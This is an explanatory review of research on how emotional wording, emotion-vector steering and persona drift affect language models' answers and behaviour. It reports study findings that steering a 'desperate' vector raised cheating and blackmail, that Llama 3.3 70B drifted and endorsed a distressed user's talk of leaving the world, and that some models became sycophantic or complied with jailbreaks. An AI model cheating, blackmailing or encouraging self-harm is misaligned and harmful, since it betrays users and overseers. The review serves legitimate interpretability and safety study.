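If emotional wording works by increasing a model's activation along an emotion vector, then adding that vector directly should change answers in similar ways. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, mainly in Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on. In one condition, the prompt gave the model an emotional persona or a short scene and had it simulate a feeling. In the other, the researchers added emotion vectors to the model's activations. They measured choices and judgements from psychology experiments, not accuracy on test questions.

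One task offered a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble. For example, a 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so someone who only wants to maximise the average would choose it over a sure $5. With no emotion induced, the model followed this rule almost exactly. Even a prompt for mild fear made it refuse every gamble, and anger made it accept gambles worth less than the sure amount. With a fear vector added to its activations, it gambled less but still responded to the size of the prize, as frightened people do.

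Steering and prompting sometimes had opposite effects. Sadness makes people a little more willing to bet on unknown odds. Steering the model towards sadness did the same, but a sad prompt made it slightly less willing. Steering didn't always match human behaviour better than prompting, though. Angry people give less to welfare recipients, while the model steered towards anger gave more. Overall, Tak and colleagues found that steering had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting.

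The model's written reasoning suggests why the results differ. When given a fear prompt, the model reasoned calmly that it ought to show fear and should therefore avoid the gamble. With a fear vector, the reasoning itself sounded frightened. Tak and colleagues describe this as the difference between thinking about emotion and emotional thinking. A model can think about emotion without being in an emotional state, as long as it knows how frightened people behave and follows the instruction.

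This weakens the idea that a prompt and a vector are two ways of doing the same thing. But these prompts assigned the model a feeling, which is much more direct than a user's remark about a career. The experiment doesn't show whether the career sentence has little effect on the reasoning or makes the model reason about what a worried user needs.

### How hard a sentence pushes

Researchers choose a steering strength for its visible effect, whether or not an ordinary prompt would produce it. The strengths vary widely across these studies.

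| Study | Where the vector goes | Strength relative to activation length |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues, preferences | Several middle layers, at the words for an activity | 0.5 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, cheating and blackmail | Throughout the test | up to 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten layers, at the last token | about 0.14 |
| Khan and colleagues | One layer, at the tokens of the text | 0.01 to 0.05 |
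| Jeong | Every layer | 0.005 to 0.05 |

The figure for Wang and colleagues is converted from their own scale, using the length of the model's activation vectors (3,072 numbers). Even so, the strengths aren't fully comparable, because the effect of a vector added at every layer can accumulate.

An emotional sentence in a prompt probably affects answers less than steering does. Steering can act on every token of a long answer, whereas the emotion activations measured in a model mostly reflect nearby text and change as the text continues. Steering also raises one emotion without changing the rest of the activations. An anxious message changes many things together, including how the model represents the user's situation. Training exposed the model to many such combinations, but possibly not to the activations that steering creates.

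Cheating rose by about 65 points as the strength of "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1, an average of 3.25 points for each 0.01. If a sentence about the user's career raised the reading by 0.004 on the same scale (an invented figure) and the curve were straight, cheating would rise by 1.3 points. Detecting that increase would take thousands of runs, and it would resemble the small changes in accuracy that emotional prompts produce. The curve may not be straight, however. GPT-2's sudden switch from anger to joy shows that a small change in activation can have no effect until it reaches a threshold and then have a large one.

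Researchers could settle this directly by measuring how much the emotional sentence changes each emotion reading, compared with a neutral sentence, and then steering by exactly that amount. If steering by such a small amount doesn't change the answers, the large effects of steering at 0.05 or 0.1 are weak evidence about how emotional prompts work.

### Testing the whole chain

Steering with a realistic strength still wouldn't show that emotional wording changes answers through the emotion representation. That requires a mediation test, which compares four versions of the same run. Let A(w, m) be the model's accuracy when the prompt has wording w and the emotion readings have the values they would have under wording m, where w and m can each be emotional (e) or neutral (n).

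- Total effect of the wording: A(e, e) − A(n, n)
- Effect of transplanting the emotional prompt's readings into the neutral prompt: A(n, e) − A(n, n)
- Effect left after resetting the emotional prompt's readings to their neutral values: A(e, n) − A(n, n)

Suppose accuracy is 60% with the neutral prompt and 64% with the emotional one, a total effect of 4 points. If transplanting the readings gives 63%, the readings alone produce 3 of those points. If resetting them leaves 61%, only 1 point remains without them. The emotion representation would then account for about three quarters of the effect. The two results don't have to add up to the total effect, and the table shows what other hypothetical results would mean.

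| Neutral prompt | Emotional prompt | Neutral prompt, emotional readings | Emotional prompt, neutral readings | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 63% | 61% | The emotion representation carries most of the effect |
| 60% | 64% | 60% | 64% | The effect comes from something else |
| 60% | 64% | 63% | 63% | The wording has two overlapping routes, and either can produce most of the effect |
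| 60% | 64% | 60% | 60% | The effect needs both the wording and the readings |

None of the steering experiments described here includes this test for task accuracy, so it remains untested whether wording affects accuracy through the model's internal representations. The nearest evidence comes from the blackmail scenario, where Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings before the model began its answer. This pattern is consistent with mediation, but six prompts are few, and the team didn't reset the readings to see whether the differences in blackmail disappeared.

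The transplant itself is simple. If v is an emotion vector of length 1, and r(e) and r(n) are the readings along it under the two prompts, the new activations are

h′(n) = h(n) + (r(e) − r(n)) v

If v = (1, 0), the neutral activation is (0.5, 7) and the emotional reading is 2, the result is (2, 7), so only the emotion reading changes. The two sentences need the same number of tokens so that their positions match. The researcher also has to repeat the change at every layer, because later layers could otherwise restore the old reading from the career sentence. Emotion vectors also overlap, so transplanting a set of directions together is safer, much as Khan and colleagues removed eight at once.

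A matched control would transplant the same amount of activation along random directions. If that also raised accuracy from 60% to 63%, the gain would come from disturbing the model, not from emotion. The test needs thousands of questions because splitting a 4-point effect into 3-point and 1-point shares requires detecting differences of about one point.

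## Evidence for a change of persona

According to the persona explanation, emotional wording changes the character behind the answer. This could mean three things. Suppose a user asks which of two job contracts to sign and adds that they are close to tears. The model might change character and answer like an old friend instead of an AI assistant, with confident advice and no mention of what it doesn't know. It might remain the assistant but react as a considerate person would, perhaps by reading the contracts again or softening bad news. Or it might change only its style, adding a sympathetic opening sentence to the recommendation it would have given anyway. A change of style can't make a factual answer more accurate.

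### Dialogue as role-play

The theory comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper describes a base model that receives the script of a conversation, with a short description of one speaker as a helpful assistant. Since the model predicts text, the most plausible next line is what someone who fits that description would write. Every user message adds to the description and can override it, so the tone of a conversation can change the role. For example, the love triangle is a familiar plot, so a conversation that resembles one can lead the model to write as a rejected lover.

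They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the model has to "think of" an object. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but if you ask the model to reveal its object and then regenerate the reply, it may name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, they argue, a model keeps a distribution over the characters that fit the text so far, and each message narrows it without the model ever committing to a single character. A sentence about a career would then make some characters more likely, much as a model infers the source of a text in the training-text explanation.

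*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to modern assistants, proposing that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that post-training never defines this character coherently. If so, emotional wording would have the most influence where the character is least defined, such as in how to treat an upset user, and the least on a question like 17 × 24.

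Shanahan and colleagues use role-play to describe behaviour, and they explicitly decline to claim that the network contains separate representations of its characters. Their view therefore can't explain a change in accuracy by itself. Such an explanation needs a persona that researchers can measure and change.

### Measuring a persona

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It generates responses with and without the trait and takes the difference between their average activations. Researchers can then measure a model's activations along this vector or use it to steer the model, as they do with emotion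 vectors. If the career sentence made a model more careful, activation along the vector for inventing facts should be lower than with a neutral sentence. If it only made the model more eager to please, activation along the sycophancy vector should be higher.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters rather than single traits, and tried to locate the assistant among them in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and wrote five prompts for each. With every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They used a judge model to remove responses in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. They also averaged the activations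 for the model with no role.

The main direction of variation among the role vectors ran from fantastical characters such as "bard" and "leviathan" to professional ones such as "evaluator" and "reviewer". The roles' positions along it were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale from 0 to 1 across all the roles, the model's default persona was 0.03 from the professional end. On each of the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all fully played roles. A high value on this axis means the model is close to its default persona.

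The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, not which character has replaced it. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon was more likely to comply with a harmful request. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found individual features that move a model between assistant and role-play, and it also treats such an axis as a measuring scale rather than the one true direction of the assistant.

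### What moves a model away from its default

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations to test whether ordinary topics could shift a model along the axis. Another model played the user, and each of the three target models had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of topic. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The result was the same with three different models playing the user, but simulated distress may differ from real distress.

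Where a response fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. From a numerical summary of that message alone, the researchers could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in the response's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. A single emotional message might therefore be enough to shift the persona, without a gradual build-up. The kinds of message that led to the lowest readings were disclosures of emotional vulnerability (such as an account of hands shaking in a pottery class), demands that the model reflect on itself, demands that it describe its experiences, and requests to write in a particular author's voice.

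This is the best evidence that emotional conversations can change a model's persona, but it doesn't isolate emotion. Therapy conversations differ from coding ones in subject as well as emotion, and the summary of a message contains both. The persona measurement is also averaged over the response itself, so consoling text may look less like the default persona simply because that persona rarely writes it, even if the persona hasn't changed. A cleaner comparison would ask the model the same question with and without the distress.

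You would also expect the career sentence to have much less effect than a confession. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, editing and practical instructions kept the models near the Assistant persona, and most benchmark questions resemble these. If the career sentence follows a request to classify a movie review, the request probably influences the persona more than the sentence does. Lu and colleagues didn't test such prompts.

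When drift occurs, it affects what the model will do. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the Assistant persona as a distressed user became attached to the model, and eventually endorsed the user's talk of leaving the world behind. Across thousands of conversations that began with a role prompt, the position of the first response correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model complied with a harmful request in the next turn.

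Lu and colleagues then prevented the drift by setting a minimum reading τ on the axis v:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the reading is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2v, but it changes nothing if the reading is 5 or more. Applying the formula to a block of layers at once reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) by nearly 60%. The models' combined performance on instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall, and some settings raised individual scores slightly. With the minimum in place, Llama recognised the same distressed user's messages as signs of a serious problem.

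So the model's position on the axis had a large effect on harmful behaviour and little effect on benchmark scores. This is only weak evidence about emotional prompts and accuracy, since benchmark questions already tend to keep a model near its default and the researchers picked the best setting after trying many. But the technique would provide the missing control for testing whether the career sentence improves accuracy by changing the character. If it does, the effect should shrink when the model's position on the axis can't fall. If the effect doesn't shrink, either the same assistant must be producing it or the relevant shift lies along another direction.

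### Before and after post-training

If the same assistant reacts to emotional wording as a person would, the next question is where that reaction comes from. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the same emotion vectors for both. They took readings just before the assistant's reply to neutral and emotionally challenging questions. The challenging ones included a user who had cut off their family in favour of the model, and a question about how the model felt about its own retirement.

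Across the emotions, the base and post-trained readings had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The base readings can therefore predict about 69% and 45% of the variation in the post-trained readings (the squares of the correlations). This suggests that much of the pattern exists before post-training, although post-training changes it more on challenging prompts.

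The change itself was similar in both settings. Readings rose for restrained emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and fell for outwardly expressive ones such as "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes on neutral and challenging prompts had a correlation of 0.90. This matters for emotional wording because a model's reaction is the difference between two readings:

reaction after post-training = reaction before + (shift on emotional prompt − shift on neutral prompt)

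Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model's "enthusiastic" reading is 0.02 after a neutral prompt and 0.05 after a flattering one. If post-training lowers both by 0.04, the readings become −0.02 and 0.01. The model is less enthusiastic overall, but flattery still raises the reading by 0.03. If post-training shifted both readings by exactly the same amount, as in this example, the whole reaction to flattery would come from pretraining.

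The shifts were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts, and a correlation of 0.90 shows only that the same emotions tended to rise and fall. Still, the result suggests that this model acquired most of its reactions to emotional wording in pretraining, and that post-training mainly made its overall tone quieter. Lu and colleagues found something similar for the persona as a whole. When they added the Assistant Axis to base models, the models more often described themselves as having jobs such as therapist or consultant, and traits such as friendliness.

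When asked about its retirement, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 called itself an assistant created by Anthropic to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Its pretraining text probably contained material about AI assistants, so a reaction learned in pretraining need not come from how people treat each other. The challenging prompts were also different questions, not neutral questions with an emotional sentence added, so the comparison covers emotional situations in general.

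When a user called Claude Sonnet 4.5 basically perfect, the base version said it was flattered, while the post-trained version said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Post-training that rewards agreeable answers is one possible cause of the sycophancy that Patel and Liang found in GPT-4o mini, but post-training seems to have had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Role prompts and accuracy

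The persona explanation can account for better answers only if changing the persona changes accuracy. Researchers have tested this many times in the most direct way, by telling the model who it is. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023, later extended to newer models) tested 162 roles in prompts for 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. No role was significantly better than using none. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. For two of the Qwen2.5 models, none of the 162 roles had a significant effect.

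Choosing the best role separately for each question would have raised accuracy a lot, but that score has the same selection problem as EmotionPrompt's "best stimulus" scores. When Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to pick a good role in advance, the classifiers often did no better than random choice.

Expert roles do a little better in *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. An expert role that matched the task helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of the tasks when given a fairly specific specialism. With very narrow specialisms, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

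The same models also responded to details that shouldn't matter. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave them a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst persona in each group, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but chance is unlikely to produce a drop of that size. A favourite colour probably implies nothing about someone's ability at algebra, so when an emotional sentence changes a score, the change doesn't have to reflect the abilities of any character.

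*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports MMLU accuracy of 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, because only a double one gives less. With a mathematics expert persona, it added 3 and 6 to get "9 outcomes".

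Although personas lowered accuracy, a long "safety monitor" persona raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, and a very short one raised it by about half as much. A judge model also gave responses written with personas higher scores for writing, role-play and extracting information from text, where tone and format matter. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with what models learn in post-training and interfere with recalling what they learned in pretraining. The accuracy results don't fully establish this, because longer personas add text, and any long irrelevant text might lower accuracy. Results from models trained to imitate another model's reasoning suggest that text length matters, because every persona improved their scores on reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it fitted the task.

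Answers to open questions show a similar split between manner and substance. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), an expert role raised the average score from 4.376 to 4.387 on 850 questions that asked for advice, but lowered it from 4.435 to 4.330 on 284 questions that asked for an explanation of a concept. The role tended to make answers more cautious and professional, which suits advice, but it also added jargon and hedging.

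If emotional wording shifts a model's persona the way an assigned role does, the shift can explain changes in tone, caution and agreement much better than it can explain gains in accuracy. This matches the experiments with emotional prompts, in which tone changed far more than accuracy.

### Assigned and induced personas

A defender of the persona explanation can reply that telling a model who it is differs from giving it a reason to respond differently. An emotional sentence describes the user's situation without assigning the model a role, and any change in the assistant follows from that description.

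Part of this reply is well supported. Lu and colleagues gave models roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" The models usually took on the job but kept the identity of an AI. When told it was a debugger, Qwen replied that its name was Qwen. It introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, only when the researchers steered it away from the Assistant. Many role prompts in the accuracy studies may therefore have changed the job but not the persona. If so, unchanged accuracy scores are weak evidence about the effect of a real change of persona. Tak and colleagues' comparison of fear prompts with fear vectors also suggests that an instruction and an induced state can differ.

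Descriptions of the user resemble emotional wording more closely than roles given to the model do, and they can affect accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that prompts of the form "You are talking to a lawyer" did slightly better than "You are a lawyer". *Who's Asking?* (2025) added descriptions of the person asking to five sets of factual questions and tested six models on them. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, descriptions unrelated to the question lowered accuracy by up to 55% of its original value, which would take a model from 60% to 27%. Descriptions that fitted the question raised accuracy for almost all the models, though only three of the gains were significant. A fitting description may also reveal something about the topic, so these gains may not come from a better persona.

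Personas can also come from training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes rewriting responses to add empathy, reassurance and a friendly tone, with strict instructions to keep every fact unchanged. Models trained on the rewritten responses still became less reliable and more sycophantic, so a model's manner can affect its correctness. However, the effect was harmful, and training changes a model far more permanently than one sentence in a prompt does.

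The reply therefore leaves the persona explanation possible but does not show that it accounts for changes in accuracy. It also makes the explanation harder to test, because anyone can dismiss a null result by saying that the prompt failed to induce the right persona. To avoid this, researchers would have to check for a change of persona independently of the score, by measuring the Assistant Axis and the persona vectors for the career sentence and a matched neutral one. They could then run the same mediation test on these readings as on the emotion readings.

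## Whether any explanation needs affect-like states

When an emotional prompt gets a better answer, one natural explanation is that the user's worry made the model worried too, so it took more care. This explanation combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means for worry |
|---|---|
| Representation | The model's activations contain a concept of worry, which a probe can read |
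| Influence | That representation changes what the model writes |
| Affect-like state | The model has an internal state of its own that plays the role worry plays in a person |
| Feeling | The model feels the worry |

Probe studies provide good evidence that several models represent emotion concepts. Steering experiments provide good evidence that these representations influence behaviour such as cheating, and weaker evidence that they influence accuracy. Sofroniew and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts drive emotion-like behaviour. Their definition does not include an affect-like state.

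### What each explanation needs

The training-text explanation requires only that the model has learned to pair a phrase with the text that usually follows it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues edited one stage of training so that "duck duck goose", a phrase with no emotional meaning, prompted reasoning. A model that learned the pairing by meaning would also need a concept of worry, to treat "my job depends on this" like "this is very important to my career". But it would use that concept as it uses the concept of a city or a verb, to predict what text comes next.

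The salience explanation requires the model to treat the emotional sentence as emphasis, and capital letters might work just as well. The length explanation requires the wording to produce a longer answer, and the attention explanation requires it to change the model's attention weights on the words of the task. An emotion concept could play a part in any of these processes, but none of them depends on it.

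The persona explanation needs more, because characters have emotions. To write like a worried friend, a model has to represent worry, and that representation has to affect its words.

The version that comes closest to needing an affect-like state is that the assistant stays the same character but reacts as a considerate person would. A nurse who notices that a patient is frightened checks the dose again out of concern, and that concern may also make her impatient with a colleague an hour later. A model can produce the second check without any concern of its own, by representing the patient's fear and writing what a considerate assistant would do about it. The explanation would need an affect-like state only if the patient's fear also had a carryover effect on the model's behavior in an unrelated task, like the nurse's impatience with her colleague.

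A novelist can write a frightened character without being afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that calling the model's emotion representations "just" character simulation underrates them, because a language model works by playing the assistant. A model playing a desperate assistant may write code that actually runs and does damage, which a character in a novel can't do. This is a good argument that the representations' influence matters, but it doesn't show that the model has affect-like states of its own.

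### Questionnaires for anxious models

Some researchers describe models as anxious and measure the anxiety with questionnaires designed for people. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave twelve models the 21 statements of the STICSA anxiety questionnaire, such as "I feel agonized over my problems." For each one, the model had to choose "almost never", "occasionally", "often" or "almost always".

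Models can favour an option because of its position, so the researchers tried all 24 orders of the four options. They also reworded every statement, in case the models had seen the questionnaire in training. Six models gave answers stable enough for further testing: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, PaLM 2 and Falcon-40B-Instruct. The correlation between Falcon's answers to the original and reworded statements was 0.514, just above the minimum of 0.5.

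To induce anxiety, Coda-Forno and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write texts of about 100 words on something that made them feel anxious. They also had them write neutral texts about a fact they knew, such as who invented the chocolate chip cookie. The researchers then put one of these texts before each statement. All six models had higher anxiety scores after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. Four also scored higher after the anxious texts than with no text. GPT-3 and Falcon didn't, perhaps because their scores were already high.

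Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, tested GPT-4 with a different questionnaire, the state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. Its 20 statements are about the present moment, such as "I am tense", and total scores run from 20 to 80. The researchers put one of five first-person accounts of a traumatic experience, each about 300 words long, before each statement. In another condition, they followed the account with one of five relaxation exercises of similar length.

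| Condition | Average score | Range across texts | Usual label for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 30.8 | | No or low anxiety |
| Traumatic account | 67.8 | 61.6 (car accident) to 77.2 (military) | High anxiety |
| Traumatic account, then relaxation | 44.4 | 35.6 (exercise written by ChatGPT) to 54 (winter scene) | Moderate to high anxiety |

The published scores for the individual combinations average 45.3, slightly higher than the reported average, because the printed average for one exercise is too low. Neutral texts raised the score less than the traumatic accounts did, and lowered it less than the relaxation exercises did.

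These effects are large, but a questionnaire answer is also text that the model predicts from the prompt. If the prompt contains a first-person account of an ambush followed by the statement "I am tense", the answer that best continues the text is "Very much so". Someone filling in the form on behalf of the narrator would give the same answer without being tense.

Details of both studies make this reading more likely. Ben-Zion and colleagues sent each of the 20 statements to GPT-4 separately, repeating the whole account each time, so nothing could carry over from one statement to the next. The total score therefore sums 20 separate responses to the same account rather than measuring one state that lasted through the questionnaire. Coda-Forno and colleagues used the trait version of STICSA, which in people measures a lasting tendency to be anxious. A hundred words of text shouldn't change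 a lasting tendency, so the higher scores suggest that the answers followed the text. Other models had written the anxious descriptions that four of the six models received.

Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers on an anxiety scale designed for people, and they state that models can't experience emotions in a human way. Yet they also conclude that emotional text negatively affects GPT-4 and suggest relaxation texts as a way to manage its biases, although they didn't measure bias.

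### Anxious text and biased answers

Coda-Forno and colleagues measured bias, which is more informative because the task has nothing to do with anxiety. They asked questions that gave too little information to answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that the text doesn't say, and choosing either person counts as biased. To test whether anxious texts made biased answers more common, they added 30 more texts with three levels of anxiety.

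Anxious texts made biased answers more common, but so did neutral texts, such as a passage about cookies. In a statistical model that also included the anxiety score, the coefficients were 0.62 for anxious texts and 0.71 for neutral ones, a statistically indistinguishable difference. If a language model gave biased answers half the time with no text, these coefficients would mean biased answers 65% of the time after an anxious text and 67% after a neutral one, at the same anxiety score.

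The anxiety score did have a small effect of its own. Each extra unit on the questionnaire raised the coefficient by 0.08 (p = 0.02), which would take a model from 50% biased answers to 52%. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence that more anxious prompts lead to more bias, but they also report that the link held within the neutral texts, where there was little anxiety to induce. One possible explanation is that some texts make a model more likely to commit to a definite answer, which could lead it to choose "often" on the questionnaire and "the grandfather" on the bias test with no anxiety involved. The researchers suggest something similar about the neutral texts, which were requests for a fact and may have put the models in the context of a knowledge test.

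Anxiety scores and the share of biased answers rose together in only four of the six models. Claude 1 and GPT-4 were the exceptions, and GPT-4's training data had included the bias test. So the evidence that anxiety scores predict biased answers doesn't extend to GPT-4, the model that Ben-Zion and colleagues tried to calm.

A better questionnaire study would check whether a model's answers describe the model or the text. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) gives questionnaire items to 82 base models and 101 post-trained ones, each item in its own context. It uses a neutral prompt and one that asks the model to simulate a human, and reports the gap between the two sets of scores. Its controls include repeated items and opposite pairs, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed", which can expose a model that agrees with everything.

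The same idea would work for the trauma experiment. A researcher could ask GPT-4 to rate its own state after reading each account and, separately, the narrator's. If the two ratings matched for every account, the simplest conclusion would be that the questionnaire measures how well the model understood the story.

### Criteria for an affect-like state

Human emotions have features that can serve as criteria for affect-like states. They last for a while, belong to the person who has them, and affect many kinds of behaviour, and people can regulate them, for example by calming down. The table applies these criteria to the findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are the most detailed available.

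| Criterion | What Sofroniew and colleagues found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Earlier emotional text affects later activations, but no probe found a lasting state | Not shown |
| Belonging to the model itself | The same representations serve the user, the assistant and fictional characters | Not shown |
| General effects across tasks | Steering changes preferences, cheating, blackmail and sycophancy | Mostly met |
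| Regulation | Some patterns suggest it, with no direct test | Open |

The best candidate for a persistent state came from a classifier that picked a character's emotion from 15 options, where chance accuracy was 6.7%. It was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% of the time when the character talked about a neutral topic. This looks like a state that exists even when unexpressed, but the classifier didn't generalise to ordinary documents.

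Emotional context has some lasting effect. In one experiment, a user said their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the model's later layers still differed between the two versions during the shared description, and the "happy" reading just before the reply was higher in the "good" version.

Sofroniew and colleagues question whether persistence is a fair criterion. Brains need continuing activity to maintain a state, whereas a transformer can access earlier tokens through attention. A model could therefore recompute an emotion at each step and behave consistently without storing it in between.

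This is a reasonable point about mechanism, but a weaker criterion would include too much. A transformer can also look back at the name of the user's dog, which is not an emotion. If looking back counts as persistence, then persistence no longer distinguishes emotions from any other fact in the prompt, and the other criteria have to distinguish them.

The harder criterion to meet is that the state belongs to the model. Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" in their dialogues with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and got almost the same probes. They suggest this is because humans act as agents from birth, while a language model first learns to generate text about everyone and only later takes on the assistant's role. They can't rule out a representation specific to the assistant that their probes missed, especially since they derived their emotion vectors from artificial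 stories.

The evidence for general effects is much stronger. In addition to the effects of the "desperate" and "calm" vectors, steering away from "nervous" raised the rate of blackmail, and the model's output then contained few moral reservations about it. However, these effects came from steering, not from emotional wording in a prompt.

The evidence for emotional regulation is only suggestive. When a user wrote an excited message full of exclamation marks, the "calm" reading stayed near zero on the message but rose on the assistant's measured reply. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the representation of the other speaker's emotion partly reflects how the present speaker might respond to it, and they mention the possibility of "emotional regulation" circuits. But a calm reply could simply be good conversational style, and no experiment tested whether the model brings its own state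 back towards normal, as regulation would require.

### Whether emotion words are the right words

*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that emotion labels can't explain emotion in a model. If researchers find a direction from examples labelled "guilt" and then use it to explain why the model expresses guilt, they have only applied the label again. Describing guilt by psychological dimensions such as unpleasantness helps only a little, because unpleasantness is itself an emotional idea.

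*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* proposes an alternative from linguistics, where one school holds that about 65 simple concepts, such as "want", "know", "bad" and "because", can define all others. On this view, guilt is roughly having done something bad, feeling bad because of it and not wanting it to have happened. The paper uses pairs of sentences that differ in one such concept, such as "The nurse wants to play the piano" and "The nurse played the piano". Simple classifiers detected 30 of the 32 concepts tested in all four models. In Llama-3.2-1B, steering with a direction built from these concepts changed the model's emotion about three times as much as steering with the best psychological dimension did.

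That steering result comes from one very small model, chosen because its emotion readings were close to linear. Adding the directions for "I", "do" and "bad" doesn't produce the direction for guilt, and the paper rejects the version of its theory that would require it to. The definition of guilt still includes feeling bad, so some of the emotion seems to remain in the supposedly simpler parts.

The circularity objection is strong against the claim that a model writes sad text because its "sad" vector is active. It is much weaker against the finding that the "desperate" vector raises cheating, because the stories used to build that vector weren't selected for cheating at code. It is strongest against the anxiety questionnaires, where a text about anxiety leads to answers about anxiety, which researchers then attribute to anxiety.

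Another objection is that the emotion words used to label the vectors suggest more than the vectors represent. In a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became more active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The "surprised" vector peaked when a user mentioned an attachment that wasn't there. During training tasks, the "panicked" vector was active when a list had 21 customers but the document gave a total of 20. You could describe these without emotion words, as signals of a shrinking budget, a failed assumption and an inconsistency. Steering with the "desperate" vector also produced cheating accompanied by calm, orderly prose, which isn't how most people behave when they are desperate.

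In Anthropic's summary of the study, Sofroniew and colleagues defend using emotion words to describe models. They argue that "desperate" refers to a specific pattern that researchers can measure, and that engineers who refused to use such words would miss its effects. They accept that people who attribute human emotions to models may trust them too much or become too attached.

The better name for the vector is the one that predicts more. "Budget pressure" fits the coding session but doesn't explain why the same vector responded in the blackmail scenario to an executive begging a colleague to keep his affair secret. "Desperate" fits both cases, and it correctly suggests that "calm" should have the opposite effect on cheating. However, it wrongly suggests that the desperation would be visible in the text.

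Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. On this view, a model with a genuine affect-like state would have an emotion, even without a body. Others tie emotion to the body, so they would say a language model couldn't have an emotion whatever its activations did, because it has no heart rate or hormones. Functionalists could still reject the present evidence that models have emotions, because part of the role emotions play in people is that they last and belong to someone.

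Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their results as showing that models represent emotion concepts and that these representations influence behaviour, but they caution against concluding that models feel anything. They leave open whether machines can have subjective experience, and add that the distinction between representing emotions and feeling them may not matter for understanding behaviour. That seems right for emotional prompts, since every experiment covered here could have the same result whether or not the model felt anything.

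### What would show that an affect-like state is needed

Everything a language model does depends on its weights and input text, so you can always describe the effect of emotional wording as a response to text. An affect-like state would be worth assuming if it predicted behaviour that the simpler explanations miss.

An emotion connects many causes to many effects. Being late, losing money and hearing bad news can all make a person anxious, and the anxiety then affects everything from driving to arithmetic. If a model had one such state, the effect of cause i on behaviour j should split into two parts:

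E(i, j) = a(i) × b(j)

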